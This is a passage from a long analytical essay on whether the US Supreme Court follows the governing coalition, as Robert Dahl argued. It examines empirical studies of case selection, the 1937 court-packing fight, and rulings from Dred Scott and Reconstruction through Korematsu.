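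Justices can also choose when to retire, and many wait for a president and Senate likely to appoint someone with similar views. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that the last justice to retire when the other side was likely to fill the seat was Thurgood Marshall, who was in poor health. Clarence Thomas replaced him in 1991. The clearest change of sides since then came in 2020, when Ruth Bader Ginsburg, a liberal, died and President Donald Trump replaced her with Amy Coney Barrett, a conservative.

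In the worked example, all nine hostile justices would try to stay until their side returned to power. If it returned within a few years, they could retire and be replaced by like-minded successors, and the coalition might never get the five seats it needs. Against a lasting majority, they could only delay, because they would die or become too ill to serve before their side returned. Meanwhile, the coalition's own justices could retire early and make way for younger ones. Timed retirement helps the side that controls the Court keep it through a short spell out of office, but it gives a permanent minority only a few extra years.

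Not every justice retires while political allies can choose the successor. Samuel Alito, a 76-year-old conservative, chose to stay on in 2026 while Republicans still controlled the presidency and the Senate. A former Republican Senate lawyer told Roll Call (*Replacing Alito on the court?*, 2026) that Alito would have left already if he took the politics seriously. *Samuel Alito's missed opportunity* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats won the Senate that November and will be able to block any replacement once they take control in 2027, as Republicans blocked President Barack Obama's nominee Merrick Garland in 2016.

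If both parties now refuse to confirm each other's nominees, a president will need a Senate controlled by their own party to fill any judicial seat. This would slow appointments when different parties hold the presidency and the Senate, but not when one coalition holds both, which is the situation a permanent minority has most reason to fear.

### Choosing which cases to hear

Dahl assumed that justices vote for the policies they prefer, and that their preferences come to match the coalition's because the coalition appoints justices. Epstein, Knight and Martin (2001), in *The Supreme Court as a Strategic National Policy Maker*, thought he was right about the result but had missed the main reason for it. They argued that justices who want a lasting influence on the law must anticipate how elected officials will respond, and that they adapt their decisions to avoid defeat. Simply counting rulings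 cannot show which theory is right.

In *Judicial Majoritarianism*, Hall and Ura (2015) studied important laws, whether or not the Court had reviewed them. Most earlier researchers had studied the cases the Court decided, which leaves out every challenge it avoided. Hall and Ura took every law from 1949 to 2008 that the *New York Times* or the *Washington Post* had mentioned in its end-of-session review of Congress, then dropped 35 that had passed by voice vote because nobody had recorded who supported them. The Court heard 122 challenges to the remaining 260 laws and struck down all or part of a law 51 times.

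Hall and Ura also found a better way to tell whether a law still had majority support. Dahl had relied on the law's age. Hall and Ura used the original votes in Congress to estimate how support for each law varied with a legislator's position on a left-right scale. They then estimated the probability that the pivotal lawmaker, the least willing of those whose agreement the law would need, would back it now. A law's score can stay high for ten years if like-minded people still run Congress, or drop within two years if they lose an election.

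Hall and Ura then followed each law year by year. In the year after enactment, the probability that the Court would strike down all or part of a law was about 1.7 percent if the law's current support was one standard deviation above average. It was 3.5 percent, about twice as high, if support was one standard deviation below average. The average risk in any year was about two-thirds of 1 percent. The difference between laws with high and low support remained statistically detectable for about 25 years.

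This supports Dahl's main claim with better evidence than he had, but the claim has exceptions. The risk for well-supported laws was low, and Hall and Ura acknowledge that the Court sometimes strikes down laws with substantial support in Congress.

They found the difference in whether the Court heard a challenge at all. The Court receives more than 8,000 petitions for certiorari a year and usually accepts fewer than 100, and the justices vote on them in secret. As support for a law rose from its lowest to its highest level, the probability that the Court would hear a challenge in the year after enactment fell from 0.09 to 0.03. Once the justices had agreed to hear a challenge, current support in Congress had no detectable effect on whether they struck the law down.

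The result for rulings is less certain than the result for case selection. It rests on only 122 challenges, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one on case selection. But the effect on case selection is enough by itself to mislead anyone who judges the Court by its opinions, since the justices may look fearless in those opinions because they avoided the cases that would have required the most courage.

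Hall and Ura built on work by Anna Harvey and Barry Friedman, who tracked more than 3,700 federal laws enacted between 1987 and 2001. The Court reviewed 42 of these laws and struck down 22. In Hall and Ura's summary, Harvey and Friedman found that the probability of the Court striking down a given law was 0.00036 when an ideologically distant Congress constrained it and nearly four times higher, 0.00137, when it was unconstrained. Both figures are tiny because most federal laws are too minor for anyone to challenge. Harvey and Friedman also found that a constrained Court was less likely to hear challenges, especially to landmark laws.

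Litigants and their lawyers may share responsibility with the justices for this pattern. A case reaches the Court only if someone sues, loses in a lower court and thinks a petition is worth filing. Hall and Ura cite Ryan Owens's study of 542 petitions from the 1953 to 1993 terms that the justices had thought worth discussing. Owens found no sign that Congress or the president influenced which ones they accepted. But lawyers may have already decided not to file challenges they thought hopeless, or the justices may have dropped them before discussion. In either case, the law stays in force, as it would if the Court had upheld it, and the Court does not have to explain why.

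The justices now have more control over when they act. Washington Monthly's *The Court's Third Great Crisis* (2022) describes the growth of the emergency docket, which lets the Court issue a temporary order at any point in a lower-court case, often without oral argument or full briefing and sometimes without giving reasons. The Court can use such an order to protect a minority within days, or to let a harmful policy operate for years while the case continues without ever ruling that the policy is lawful.

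### Agreement or fear

Hall and Ura's last test bears directly on Dahl's explanation. They calculated how closely the median justice and the pivotal lawmaker agreed about each law:

shared preferences = 1 − |lawmaker's probability of support − justice's probability of support|

If the Court spares popular laws because the justices like them too, support in Congress should protect a law most when the justices and Congress largely agree. Hall and Ura found no significant difference in this protection between high and low agreement.

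Hall and Ura then measured ideological constraint, which they scored as zero when the Court's median justice fell between the median members of the House and the Senate, and otherwise as the distance from the median justice to the nearer chamber. Greater support for a law went with fewer challenges when the Court was far from Congress, but made no significant difference when it was close. They concluded that the justices avoid popular laws because they fear that an unfriendly Congress might punish them or fail to carry out their rulings.

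This contrast is weaker than the basic finding about support. It is statistically significant at the usual threshold only on a one-tailed test, which tests for a difference only in the predicted direction. Ideological distance is also an indirect measure of fear, since it measures how far apart the two institutions are rather than the justices' motives.

Even if Hall and Ura are right about fear, appointments still matter. When the Court was close to Congress, it seldom heard challenges to important laws, whether or not current lawmakers supported them. Dahl would have expected that of a Court that the coalition had appointed. Fear of retaliation seems to matter while the Court is still distant from Congress, so it can restrain hostile justices until friendlier ones are appointed to replace them.

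Independence from Congress would therefore help a minority only for a time. Justices with secure budgets and fixed seats could take cases they now avoid, but the coalition would keep appointing their successors, who would be less inclined to take them.

### Threats and the fight of 1937

Congress and the president can respond to a Court that defies them by adding seats, impeaching justices, reducing the Court's resources or its control over its work, or declining to enforce its rulings. They seldom do any of these, but the threat alone can deter the Court. According to Hall and Ura, the political scientist Tom Clark found in 2009 that the Court strikes down fewer laws when Congress considers more bills to curb it.

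Most such bills fail, so the justices can hardly be responding only to the chance that one will pass. They may also treat the bills as a sign of how angry the public is. Or Congress may introduce more of them when the Court is already in political trouble for other reasons. In either case, Clark's finding fits Hall and Ura's better than it fits the theory that justices simply vote their preferences.

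The best-known threat to the Supreme Court came from President Franklin Roosevelt. The Court had struck down much of his New Deal, and he had not been able to appoint a justice in his entire first term. Dahl put the odds against such a long wait at four to one. After winning 46 of the 48 states in 1936, Roosevelt asked Congress in February 1937 for the power to appoint an extra justice for each one who stayed on past the age of 70, up to six.

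In March the Court upheld a state minimum wage law by five votes to four, overruling Adkins v. Children's Hospital. In April it upheld the National Labor Relations Act, a central New Deal law that protected trade unions, by the same margin. Justice Owen Roberts, who had often voted against such laws, provided the fifth vote in both cases. One of the New Deal's firmest opponents on the Court then announced his retirement, and in July the Senate sent Roosevelt's plan back to committee. It never passed.

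The timing only partly supports the common account that the judges gave in to a threat. Roberts cast his vote in the minimum wage case in December 1936, before Roosevelt announced the plan. He may have been responding to the election a month earlier, or to the weakness of the legal doctrine he had been defending. The threat could have influenced the labour ruling in April 1937, though nobody can separate its effect from the election's.

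Roosevelt had appointed five justices by the end of his second term, gaining a majority on the Court by filling seats as they became vacant. Dahl thought that with average luck in when seats opened, Roosevelt's battle with the Court would never have taken place.

The defeat of Franklin Roosevelt's 1937 court-packing plan shows that court-packing is difficult even for a dominant coalition. Democrats held about three-quarters of the Senate, but many of them refused to support the plan. It failed because these members valued the Court's independence more than they resented its rulings. Those rulings had protected businesses and property owners, who had supporters in both parties. A Court that defended a group with no supporters in Congress could not count on the same help.

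Politicians again disputed the number of seats on the Supreme Court in 2026. Representative Jim Clyburn, a senior Democrat, called in August for a Supreme Court of 13 justices. Republicans responded with a constitutional amendment to fix the number at nine. The House voted 212 to 206 in favor, far short of the two-thirds the amendment needed (Kuo 2026, *A “Baker’s Dozen” Justices*).

Democrats won both chambers of Congress that November, and CBS News' *Democrats could dust off plans for Supreme Court reforms after capturing House* suggests they may revive their proposals. Trump could veto an expansion bill until January 2029, and most of the Senate's rules would favour the bill's opponents even after that. But if Clark is right, the justices may become more cautious even without a bill passing.

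### The justices' own views in race cases

Hall and Ura studied federal laws of every kind, few of which singled out a minority. In *The Supreme Court and the Protection of Minority Rights*, Romero (2000) tested three explanations for the Court's decisions in 48 constitutional cases about racial discrimination from 1954 to 1996. The first, implied by Hamilton's argument for life tenure, is that the justices defend minorities whatever the public thinks. The second is that the Court follows the majority, in which case its rulings should track white opinion. The third is that the justices follow their own ideologies.

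Romero used a consistent pattern in polls to test whether the Court followed white opinion. Most white Americans supported ending discrimination imposed by law, but most opposed active measures against segregation that had arisen in other ways. In a 1965 Gallup poll, 76 percent supported ending discrimination in voting, while in the National Election Studies surveys from 1972 to 1984, only 9 to 11 percent supported busing children to integrate schools. She therefore sorted the cases into challenges to direct discrimination by government, challenges to discrimination with only an indirect link to government, and challenges by white plaintiffs to policies meant to help minorities. A Court that followed white opinion should have favoured minorities most in the first group and least in the third.

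At first sight, it did. But the type of case had changed over time along with the justices:

| Chief justice | Cases | Direct discrimination | Indirect discrimination | Remedies | Rulings for the minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earl Warren | 20 | 80% | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| Warren Burger | 19 | 21% | 58% | 21% | 47% |
| William Rehnquist | 9 | 0% | 22% | 78% | 22% |

When Romero accounted for the justices' ideology, which she measured from newspaper editorials, the type of case no longer had a significant effect on whether the Court ruled for the minority, and neither did a general measure of how liberal the public was. More liberal Courts were significantly more likely to rule for the minority. Minorities won 65 percent of the cases overall, and Romero concluded that the Court had been independent of the public but had protected minorities reliably only when it leaned liberal.

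Romero's evidence that ideology influences rulings is stronger than her evidence that public opinion does not. The Warren Court heard no challenges to remedies and the Rehnquist Court heard none to direct discrimination, so with 48 cases she can barely separate the effect of case type from the effect of who was deciding. Even in the full model, her estimates imply that the odds of a ruling against the minority were about seven or eight times higher in cases about indirect discrimination or remedies than in cases about direct discrimination, but these estimates are too imprecise to be statistically significant. She also studied only cases that the Court had agreed to hear, so her results would not show any effect of public opinion on which cases it chose.

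Most of Romero's cases concerned state and local governments, which cannot add or impeach justices. This may explain why she found the justices following their own views, while Hall and Ura found them wary of Congress. Romero found no effect of public mood at a delay of three years, but voters elect the presidents who appoint justices, and that process can take much longer. The change from 100 percent under Warren to 22 percent under Rehnquist followed a long run of Republican appointments, though justices on both Courts had the same life tenure.

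### Whether the modern Court has escaped

Dahl expected the U.S. Supreme Court to follow whichever coalition governed. *The U.S. Supreme Court Is Not a Dahlian Court* (2022) calls on political scientists to move beyond Dahl altogether. In *Off-Balance*, Highsmith, Sen and Thelen (2025) agree and argue that today's Court instead favours conservative outcomes over the long run, partly because of how its powers work. Judicial review lets judges block laws but gives them little ability to create new programmes, so it is most useful to people who want the government to do less.

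Highsmith and colleagues also explain why a majority might now fail to reverse the Court. They cite a comparison of 32 national constitutions that found the US Constitution the hardest to amend. New legislation must get through both chambers, the Senate's own obstacles and the president. In Dahl's time Congress usually won major disputes with the Court in the end, but a deadlocked Congress may leave even a deeply unpopular ruling in place indefinitely.

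A court with a strong veto could protect a minority from new persecution, but it would help much less if the minority needed the government to act, for example by enforcing laws against private discrimination. The court could also strike those laws down. Highsmith and colleagues make a claim about the overall balance, and they acknowledge that judges have also blocked conservative policies, including some of Trump's first-term immigration measures.

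The link between elections and appointments may have weakened too. The legal scholar Pamela Karlan, whom Eisler quotes, argued in 2021 that the Senate and the Electoral College help a shrinking minority of voters to substantially control the national government. If so, appointments could keep the Court's views close to those of the officials in power but far from those of most voters. That would refute Dahl's assumption that a lawmaking majority represents a national majority, but not his claim that the Court follows those who hold power.

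Polls show that the Court is unpopular. Its approval fell to 33 percent in July 2026, the lowest in Gallup's 26-year trend (Jones 2026, *Supreme Court Job Approval Slumps to Record Low*). In September, 34 percent approved and 61 percent disapproved (Lotz 2026, *Americans' thumbs-down verdict on SCOTUS*). In the same poll, 43 percent thought the Court too conservative, 17 percent too liberal, and 35 percent about right.

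These figures do not establish a wide gap between the Court and the public on policy. The 43 percent who found the Court too conservative were the largest group but still a minority. People can also disapprove of the justices for reasons other than their rulings, such as how they got their seats. *New Survey Data on Public Perceptions of the Supreme Court* (Somin, 2026) cites a Marquette Law School poll that found majority support for most of the Court's major recent decisions. *Favorable views of Supreme Court remain near historic low* (Van Green, 2026) reports that about as many Americans viewed the Court favourably as unfavourably that summer. The evidence that the Court is at odds with the public is strongest among Democrats, only 23 percent of whom had at least a fair amount of trust in the judicial branch, down from 58 percent in 2020.

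The Court's recent rulings against Trump did not require it to defeat a lawmaking majority in Dahl's sense, because he had adopted the policies on his own authority and Congress had not passed them as laws. In 2026 the Court rejected his global tariffs, his birthright citizenship policy and his rule on voting by mail, even though six of the nine justices are conservatives and he appointed three of them. He complained that the justices were "not the people I interviewed". Lotz also lists several disputes that Trump won in the same year, including those over his stricter asylum rules and his decision to end temporary protection from deportation for some migrants.

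Dahl's argument would face a harder test if Democrats won the presidency in 2028 and kept Congress. The conservative justices would face a hostile government that could pass major laws and add seats to the Court. Hall and Ura's results suggest that the justices would avoid hearing many challenges to the laws with the firmest support. If the Court repeatedly struck down those laws and Congress could not respond, Dahl's critics would have much stronger evidence than they have now.

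Even then, the coalition might only need to wait. With three liberal justices already on the Court, it would need to replace two conservatives. At the rate of vacancies since 1970, that would take about six years if the next two vacancies were conservative seats, and longer if conservative justices delayed retirement in the hope of a Republican president.

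## Dred Scott and Reconstruction: when the Court protected the stronger side

Between 1857 and 1883, the Supreme Court struck down or narrowed several federal laws meant to stop slavery from spreading or to protect people freed from it. Critics of judicial review rely heavily on these rulings because the judges seem to have overridden national majorities that sided with the weaker group. Whether they did depends on what Congress and the president wanted at the time, and they often wanted less than the statutes required.

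### Dred Scott's suit

Dred Scott was a slave from Missouri. His owner, an army surgeon named John Emerson, took him to postings in Illinois, a free state, and at Fort Snelling, in what is now Minnesota. The Missouri Compromise of 1820 had banned slavery in that region. At Fort Snelling, Scott married Harriet Robinson, another slave, according to Gillman, Graber and Whittington's casebook chapter *Dred Scott v. Sandford*.

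In April 1846, after returning to Missouri, the couple sued for their freedom, arguing that their time on free soil had made them free. They won at trial, but Missouri's supreme court reversed, holding that under state law a slave who voluntarily came back from free soil became a slave again. The Scotts then sued in federal court and lost, and on March 6, 1857, the Supreme Court ruled against them, seven to two.

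All nine justices wrote opinions, and the precise holding has never been entirely clear, as the political scientist Mark Graber (1997) explains in *Desperately Ducking Slavery*. Lawyers usually take the holding from the opinion of Chief Justice Roger Taney, who reached two main conclusions.

Taney held that no descendant of Africans brought to the country and sold as slaves could be a citizen of the United States. Scott therefore had no right to sue in federal court as a citizen of one state against a citizen of another. Taney based this on what he took to be white opinion when the Constitution was written, which was that Black people had "no rights which the white man was bound to respect" (quoted on House Divided, a history site at Dickinson College).

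Taney also held that Congress could not ban slavery in the territories, the western lands that had not yet become states. According to Teaching American History's *Dred Scott v. Sandford*, he reasoned that a ban violated a constitutional right to hold property in slaves.

Only three other justices explicitly endorsed Taney's view of citizenship. Justice Samuel Nelson, who also voted against Scott, relied on Missouri law alone. The Court could have decided the case on that ground without addressing either of the larger questions, so the justices who went further chose to do so.

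The ruling kept the Scotts in slavery only until that May, when a new owner freed them. It also struck down a ban that Congress had already repealed in the Kansas-Nebraska Act of 1854. The ruling mattered because the new Republican Party's main aim was to ban slavery in the territories again, and the Court had now declared such a ban unconstitutional.

### How the question reached the judges

In *The Nonmajoritarian Difficulty*, Graber (1993) argues that elected politicians had asked the judges to take up the question decided in Dred Scott, although the case can easily look like judges seizing it from them.

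Party leaders win office by campaigning on issues that unite their supporters. If an issue divides those supporters, taking either side may break up the coalition, so leaders look for someone else to settle it. Judges are a convenient choice because legislators avoid a dangerous vote and activists put their energy into lawsuits instead of challenging the party's leaders. After the ruling, a politician can denounce it and still refuse to act against it, out of respect for judicial independence. Leaders may also privately favour a policy they dare not vote for, and expect judges to adopt it. Judges can act more boldly when they know that leading politicians want them to decide.

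Dahl had recognised that coalitions can split. He warned that the Court was likely to meet disaster if it tried to make national policy without substantial agreement within the ruling coalition, and he gave Dred Scott as an example. Graber adds that the coalition's leaders may want the judges to try.

Slavery was a dangerous issue for both major parties of the 1840s, the Democrats and the Whigs, because each had a Northern and a Southern wing. Their leaders mostly kept it out of national politics until the war with Mexico, when Representative David Wilmot proposed banning slavery from any land the United States gained. In 1848 a Senate committee recommended that Congress neither ban nor protect slavery in the new territories, but make it easier to bring the matter before federal judges. Senator John Clayton, who wrote the plan, said it would turn the dispute into "a constitutional and a judicial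 question".

Congress adopted the idea in the Compromise of 1850 and again in the Kansas-Nebraska Act. Both let anyone in a dispute over title to slaves in the territories concerned appeal to the Supreme Court, however little money was at stake. One senator said Congress had "enacted not a law but a lawsuit". Scott's case came from a federal court in Missouri instead, so these clauses are evidence of what Congress wanted but don't explain why the Court heard him. By 1856 party leaders from every section of the country had said they would accept the Court's answer.

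Shortly before taking office, President-elect James Buchanan, a Pennsylvania Democrat, learned that the Court would declare the Missouri Compromise unconstitutional. He urged at least one Northern justice to join the majority so that the ruling would seem to have national support. Justice Robert Grier, also from Pennsylvania, seems to have joined partly for that reason. In his inaugural address, two days before the decision, Buchanan said the issue "legitimately belongs to the Supreme Court" and promised to "cheerfully submit". He had often said that the Missouri Compromise was constitutional, and Graber concludes that he cared more about getting slavery out of party politics than about which side won.

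This evidence is strong, but politicians can invite judges to decide a question without telling them how to decide it. The justices could have upheld the old ban, or followed Nelson and said nothing about it. Appointments help explain why they did neither. Democratic presidents had chosen six of the seven justices in the majority, and five of the seven came from slave states.

### Whose majority?

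One can read Dred Scott as an attempt to stop a rising majority. Nikolas Bowie, a Harvard law professor, emphasises the Republican response in *Testimony of Nikolas Bowie* (2026), his statement to a House subcommittee. Abraham Lincoln campaigned against the ruling and won the presidency in 1860. In 1862 Congress banned slavery in the territories, which the Court had said it could not do, and in 1866 it declared Black Americans born in the country to be citizens. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery, and the Fourteenth wrote birthright citizenship into the Constitution. Congress also changed the number of justices three times between 1863 and 1869 and took away some of the Court's jurisdiction.

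The ruling can also be read as serving the coalition that had appointed the judges, and for 1857 this reading fits the evidence better. The Democrats had won the 1856 election on a platform of federal "non-interference" with slavery in the territories. The attorney general under Buchanan's predecessor had already declared the Missouri Compromise unconstitutional. On citizenship, Graber finds that nearly every state court to rule on the question before 1857 had taken the same position as Taney, as had four US attorneys general, including Taney himself in 1832. Only five states, all in New England, let Black men vote on equal terms. Republican legislators in New York and Ohio who conspicuously supported Black citizenship after the ruling soon lost office.

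Lincoln said that the Dred Scott decision "never would have been made in its present form" if the party behind it had not won the previous elections.

Even so, Buchanan had won only about 45 percent of the popular vote in a three-way race, and slaves and most free Black people could not vote at all. The majority that later reversed the ruling had not fully formed by 1857. Lincoln won in 1860 with just under 40 percent of the vote, and Republicans controlled Congress comfortably only after members from the seceding states left. In Dahl's terms, the Court had blocked a law that a future majority might pass, on behalf of a coalition that still held power.

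Graber also disputes the common belief that Dred Scott caused the Civil War by making compromise impossible. Northern Democrats regained many offices in the 1857 state elections, after the ruling. In his account, their party split when Buchanan demanded that Congress admit Kansas as a slave state under the Lecompton constitution, a fraudulent document that most Kansans seemed to oppose. Northern Democrats could accept a right to take slaves into territories where hardly anyone did so, but they couldn't accept forcing slavery on a state. He suggests that the ruling was perhaps the best compromise available.

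In *He'll Take His Stand*, Kersch reviews Graber's later book on the case, calling it good history but presenting it as a provocative defence of Taney's opinion. Graber's election evidence weakens the claim that the ruling ended any hope of compromise. But he judges the compromise by whether it could hold together the white politicians who wanted to preserve the Union, and the people whose freedom and citizenship those politicians were trading away had no part in the compromise.

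The Taney Court became more cautious after its coalition lost power. During the Civil War, Taney drafted an opinion declaring the war, conscription and Lincoln's emancipation of slaves unconstitutional, but he never found a suitable occasion to publish it.

### Slaveholders as a minority

The 1860 census counted about 394,000 slaveholders in a population of 31 million, which included nearly four million slaves. Slaveholders feared that their influence would shrink as more free states joined the Union. They asked judges to enforce a constitutional limit on what the national majority could do to them, and in Dred Scott the Court did so. Defenders of judicial review describe a minority in much the same position when they explain why minorities need courts.

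Slaveholders were outnumbered, but they dominated the Southern state governments and had great influence in the party that held the presidency. Slaves and free Black people had almost no political power, so they had the greatest need for courts to protect them from the majority, but Taney's ruling on citizenship closed the federal courts to most of them.

In *The Contemporary Debate over Supreme Court Reform*, a statement to a presidential commission, Bowie (2021) argues that the minority the Court has most often protected from federal laws is the wealthy. The wealthy can pay skilled lawyers to challenge the same law repeatedly, but each has only one vote in an election. Dahl's tally of who gained from the Court's liberty rulings is consistent with Bowie's claim.

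### Cruikshank and the Civil Rights Cases

After the Civil War, Congress sided with the weaker group. During Reconstruction, when the federal government tried to remake the defeated South, Republicans passed laws to protect Black citizens from violence and discrimination, including the Enforcement Act of 1870 and the Civil Rights Act of 1875. They relied on new constitutional amendments that let Congress enforce equal protection and forbade racial discrimination in voting.

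The Enforcement Act made it a crime to conspire to stop citizens from using their constitutional rights. After Louisiana's disputed election of 1872, a white militia attacked in the town of Colfax, targeting supporters of the Republican claimant to the governorship. It killed dozens, perhaps hundreds, of Black people, many after they had surrendered. Federal prosecutors brought nine men to trial under the Act, and a jury convicted three.

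In United States v. Cruikshank (1876), the Supreme Court held that these convictions could not stand. It reasoned that the Fourteenth Amendment restricts states and does not let Congress punish private individuals for violating other people's rights. The Fifteenth Amendment, which concerns voting, might have supported the charges, but the indictment did not specifically allege that the killers had acted because of their victims' race.

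The Civil Rights Act of 1875 banned racial discrimination in inns, theatres and public transport. In the Civil Rights Cases (1883), the Court struck this ban down by eight votes to one, again because the discrimination was private. Justice Joseph Bradley wrote that a former slave must at some stage cease to be "the special favorite of the laws". The abolitionist Frederick Douglass called the decision "a heavy calamity".

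Bowie treats these decisions as Dred Scott's successors. Congress had amended the Constitution to protect Black Americans, but the Court relied on its own reading of the amendments to strip the new laws of most of their force. White Southerners then drove Black voters from the polls and wrote segregation into law. When Black residents of Alabama challenged the state's new constitution in Giles v. Harris (1903), the Court refused to help, partly because it thought a court order would be useless if "the great mass of the white population" meant to keep them from voting.

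Bowie argues more broadly that judicial review of federal laws has mostly harmed minorities. He does not object in the same way to review of state acts, which he sees as enforcing national law. He grants that the Court has sometimes protected people from Congress, but considers those cases rare. He argues that the justices far more often deferred to Congress, as when it excluded Chinese immigrants and took land from Native American tribes.

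His evidence supports two different claims. Dred Scott and the Civil Rights Cases, in which the Court blocked laws that Congress had passed or might pass, are evidence that judicial review can harm minorities. The Chinese and Native American cases show that it often fails to help minorities, since Congress would have excluded Chinese immigrants, for example, even if the Court had had no power of review.

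### Had the politicians already retreated?

In *A Progressive Judiciary?* (2024), Joshua Braver and Gregory Elinson, also law professors, dispute the claim of harm. They argue that Bowie and other critics compare the Court with an imaginary Congress that would have kept enforcing its laws. They find that the real Congress was losing interest before the justices ruled.

The Civil Rights Act of 1875 shows how weak support for civil rights was. Senator Charles Sumner first introduced the bill in 1870, and fellow Republicans blocked it as a political liability. It failed again in 1872. In the spring of 1874, after Sumner's death, the Republican House voted down another version for fear of losing the coming elections. Republicans lost the House anyway, then passed a weakened bill, without the provisions on schools, before the new members took their seats. Enforcement depended largely on Black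 citizens bringing their own lawsuits, which few could afford. The historian Eric Foner, whom Braver and Elinson quote, writes that the law was "a dead letter" well before 1883.

President Ulysses Grant had also reduced federal enforcement in the South. He had fought the Ku Klux Klan hard in his first term, but a financial panic in 1873 made Northern voters less willing to pay for troops and trials there. That year, after lobbying by Southern leaders, he agreed to slow prosecutions. In 1875 he refused to send troops to stop a campaign of white violence in Mississippi, partly because he feared that Republicans would lose the governorship of Ohio if he did.

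The critics' best evidence that Cruikshank mattered is its timing. Bradley had first ruled against the prosecutors in June 1874, while hearing the case in a lower court, and federal officials then paused many prosecutions until the full Court decided in March 1876. Braver and Elinson report these figures for enforcement cases in the South, which come from the legal scholar James Gray Pope:

| Year | Cases resolved | Convictions |
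|---|---|---|
| 1873 | 1,148 | 466 |
| 1874 | 890 | 97 |
| 1875 | 216 | 16 |
| 1876 | 108 | 2 |

The number of cases fell most steeply between 1874 and 1875, just after Bradley's opinion. But the Democrats won the House elections in the same interval, and Grant had begun to retreat the year before. The share of cases ending in conviction fell from about four in ten to one in ten in 1874, though Bradley's opinion could have affected only the second half of that year. The opinion, the political changes, or both could explain these figures.

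Later events support Braver and Elinson. Bradley had left prosecutors free to charge people who attacked voters because of their race. Presidents James Garfield and Chester Arthur used this option in the early 1880s, and prosecutions rose again, though not to the level of 1873. In Ex parte Yarbrough (1884), the Court upheld the convictions of Klansmen who had beaten a Black voter. Bowie therefore goes too far when he writes that the Court left Congress with no power to punish lynch mobs. But the new prosecutions came after white Democrats had regained control of the Southern states. Braver and Elinson concede that the earlier pause may have helped white paramilitaries and made later enforcement harder, and that the critics' case is strongest for Reconstruction.

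The two explanations are also less opposed than they look. Some historians think the Grant administration argued Cruikshank feebly because it hoped to lose. Braver and Elinson quote one who suggests it preferred to "withdraw gracefully from an undesirable policy under the semblance of a judicial mandate". If so, divided Republicans used the Court much as divided Democrats had in the 1850s. The justices made the retreat easier for politicians who would otherwise have had to take responsibility for it, but they did not force those politicians to retreat.

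### Evidence that would decide between them

Monthly records from each federal district would separate the Court's effect from that of politics better than yearly totals for the whole South. Bradley's judicial circuit ran from Georgia and Florida to Texas, so his 1874 opinion should have had its strongest immediate effect there. If convictions collapsed in those states that summer while prosecutors in the Carolinas carried on as before, the Court probably caused much of the decline. If convictions fell everywhere at the same time, or fell after cuts in money and troops, politics is the better explanation. Letters between local prosecutors and the attorney general might also show whether officials dropped cases on legal advice or on orders from Washington.

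The best comparison for the Civil Rights Cases is with the states that passed similar laws after the ruling. According to Braver and Elinson, these laws were rarely enforced either, partly because penalties were low and few Black people could afford a lawsuit. The federal ban would probably have achieved little in the 1880s even if the Court had upheld it. It might not have lasted much longer anyway, since Democrats won the presidency and both houses of Congress in 1892 and then repealed most of the remaining enforcement laws.

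But a later Congress can restore a repealed law by an ordinary vote. The Court's ruling was harder to undo because it denied that the Fourteenth Amendment gave Congress the power to pass such a law. When Congress next banned discrimination in hotels and theatres, in 1964, it relied mainly on its power over interstate commerce to get around the 81-year-old precedent.

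## Korematsu: deference in wartime

During Reconstruction, the Supreme Court struck down laws that Congress had passed to protect a minority. In the Second World War, it reviewed a policy that the president, Congress and the army had directed against another minority, Japanese Americans. The Court decided four cases about the policy in 1943 and 1944. It ruled against the government only once, a day after the army announced it was ending the policy.

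### Removal from the West Coast

On February 19, 1942, about ten weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, President Franklin Roosevelt issued Executive Order 9066. To protect against espionage and sabotage, it allowed military commanders to designate areas "from which any or all persons may be excluded". The order named no ethnic group, but Lieutenant General John DeWitt, the army commander on the West Coast, used it to remove everyone of Japanese descent but no other group as a whole.

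The order carried no criminal penalty, so the secretary of war asked Congress for one, as the Supreme Court later recounted. Both chambers passed the bill by voice vote, and on March 21 it became a crime to knowingly break a commander's restrictions, punishable by up to a year in prison, a $5,000 fine or both. The policy therefore had a new lawmaking majority behind it, in Dahl's sense, and no recorded opposition.

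DeWitt began with a curfew from 8 p.m. to 6 a.m. He then forbade people of Japanese ancestry to leave the coastal zone on their own, and issued 108 orders telling them, district by district, to report for removal. Soldiers took them to temporary "assembly centers" and then to ten guarded camps, most of them far inland. Tam reports in *Loyalty on Trial* that the government removed about 120,000 people, around two-thirds of them American citizens by birth. The rest were immigrants whom the law barred from becoming citizens, so they could not vote.

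### Hirabayashi and the curfew

Gordon Hirabayashi, a student at the University of Washington, broke the curfew and refused to report for removal. A court sentenced him to three months for each offence, to run at the same time. Because he would serve the same three months if only the curfew conviction stood, the justices could avoid the harder question of removal, according to EBSCO's summary of the case. In June 1943 the Court unanimously upheld the curfew and did not rule on removal.

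Chief Justice Harlan Stone wrote the Supreme Court's opinion in *Hirabayashi v. United States* (1943). Five years earlier, he had written the *Carolene Products* footnote on "discrete and insular minorities", and few groups fitted that description better than Japanese Americans in 1942. In *Hirabayashi*, he called distinctions between citizens based on ancestry "odious to a free people", but he let the government make one because he deferred to Congress and the president on how serious the danger was.

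### How the majority upheld exclusion

Fred Korematsu, an American citizen, stayed at home in San Leandro, California, after the army's May 1942 deadline to leave. A federal court convicted him and put him on probation, but the army confined him anyway. On December 18, 1944, the Supreme Court upheld his conviction 6–3 in *Korematsu v. United States*.

Justice Hugo Black began his majority opinion by writing that any legal restriction on a single racial group is "immediately suspect" and that courts must give it "the most rigid scrutiny". Lawyers trace the modern strict scrutiny test partly to this passage. Under that test, the government must prove that a racial restriction serves a compelling purpose and goes no further than necessary.

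Black then wrote that only "pressing public necessity" could justify such a restriction. The army had concluded that some Japanese Americans were disloyal and that it could not quickly tell which ones, and Black said the Court could not "reject as unfounded" that conclusion. He therefore accepted that the necessity was real and concluded that the army had excluded Korematsu because of the war rather than his race.

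Black's argument fails where it accepts the army's conclusion. Rigid scrutiny should have required the government to prove that it needed to remove everyone of Japanese ancestry. Black asked only whether judges could reject the army's claim, which in effect required Korematsu to disprove it without access to military intelligence. No court had taken evidence on the question.

Black did cite some later evidence of disloyalty. About 5,000 citizens of Japanese ancestry had refused to swear unqualified allegiance to the United States and renounce the Japanese emperor. But officials asked them to do this after forcing them from their homes, so some may have refused in protest.

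The majority also considered exclusion separately from detention, although Korematsu could not lawfully leave San Leandro except through an assembly center. Black said there would be "time enough" to judge detention when somebody properly raised it. The Court had used the same method in Hirabayashi, which Stone had expressly limited to the curfew, but Black relied on that case as precedent for exclusion. Because the justices reviewed the programme in pieces, they never had to decide whether the Constitution let the government imprison a whole ethnic group.

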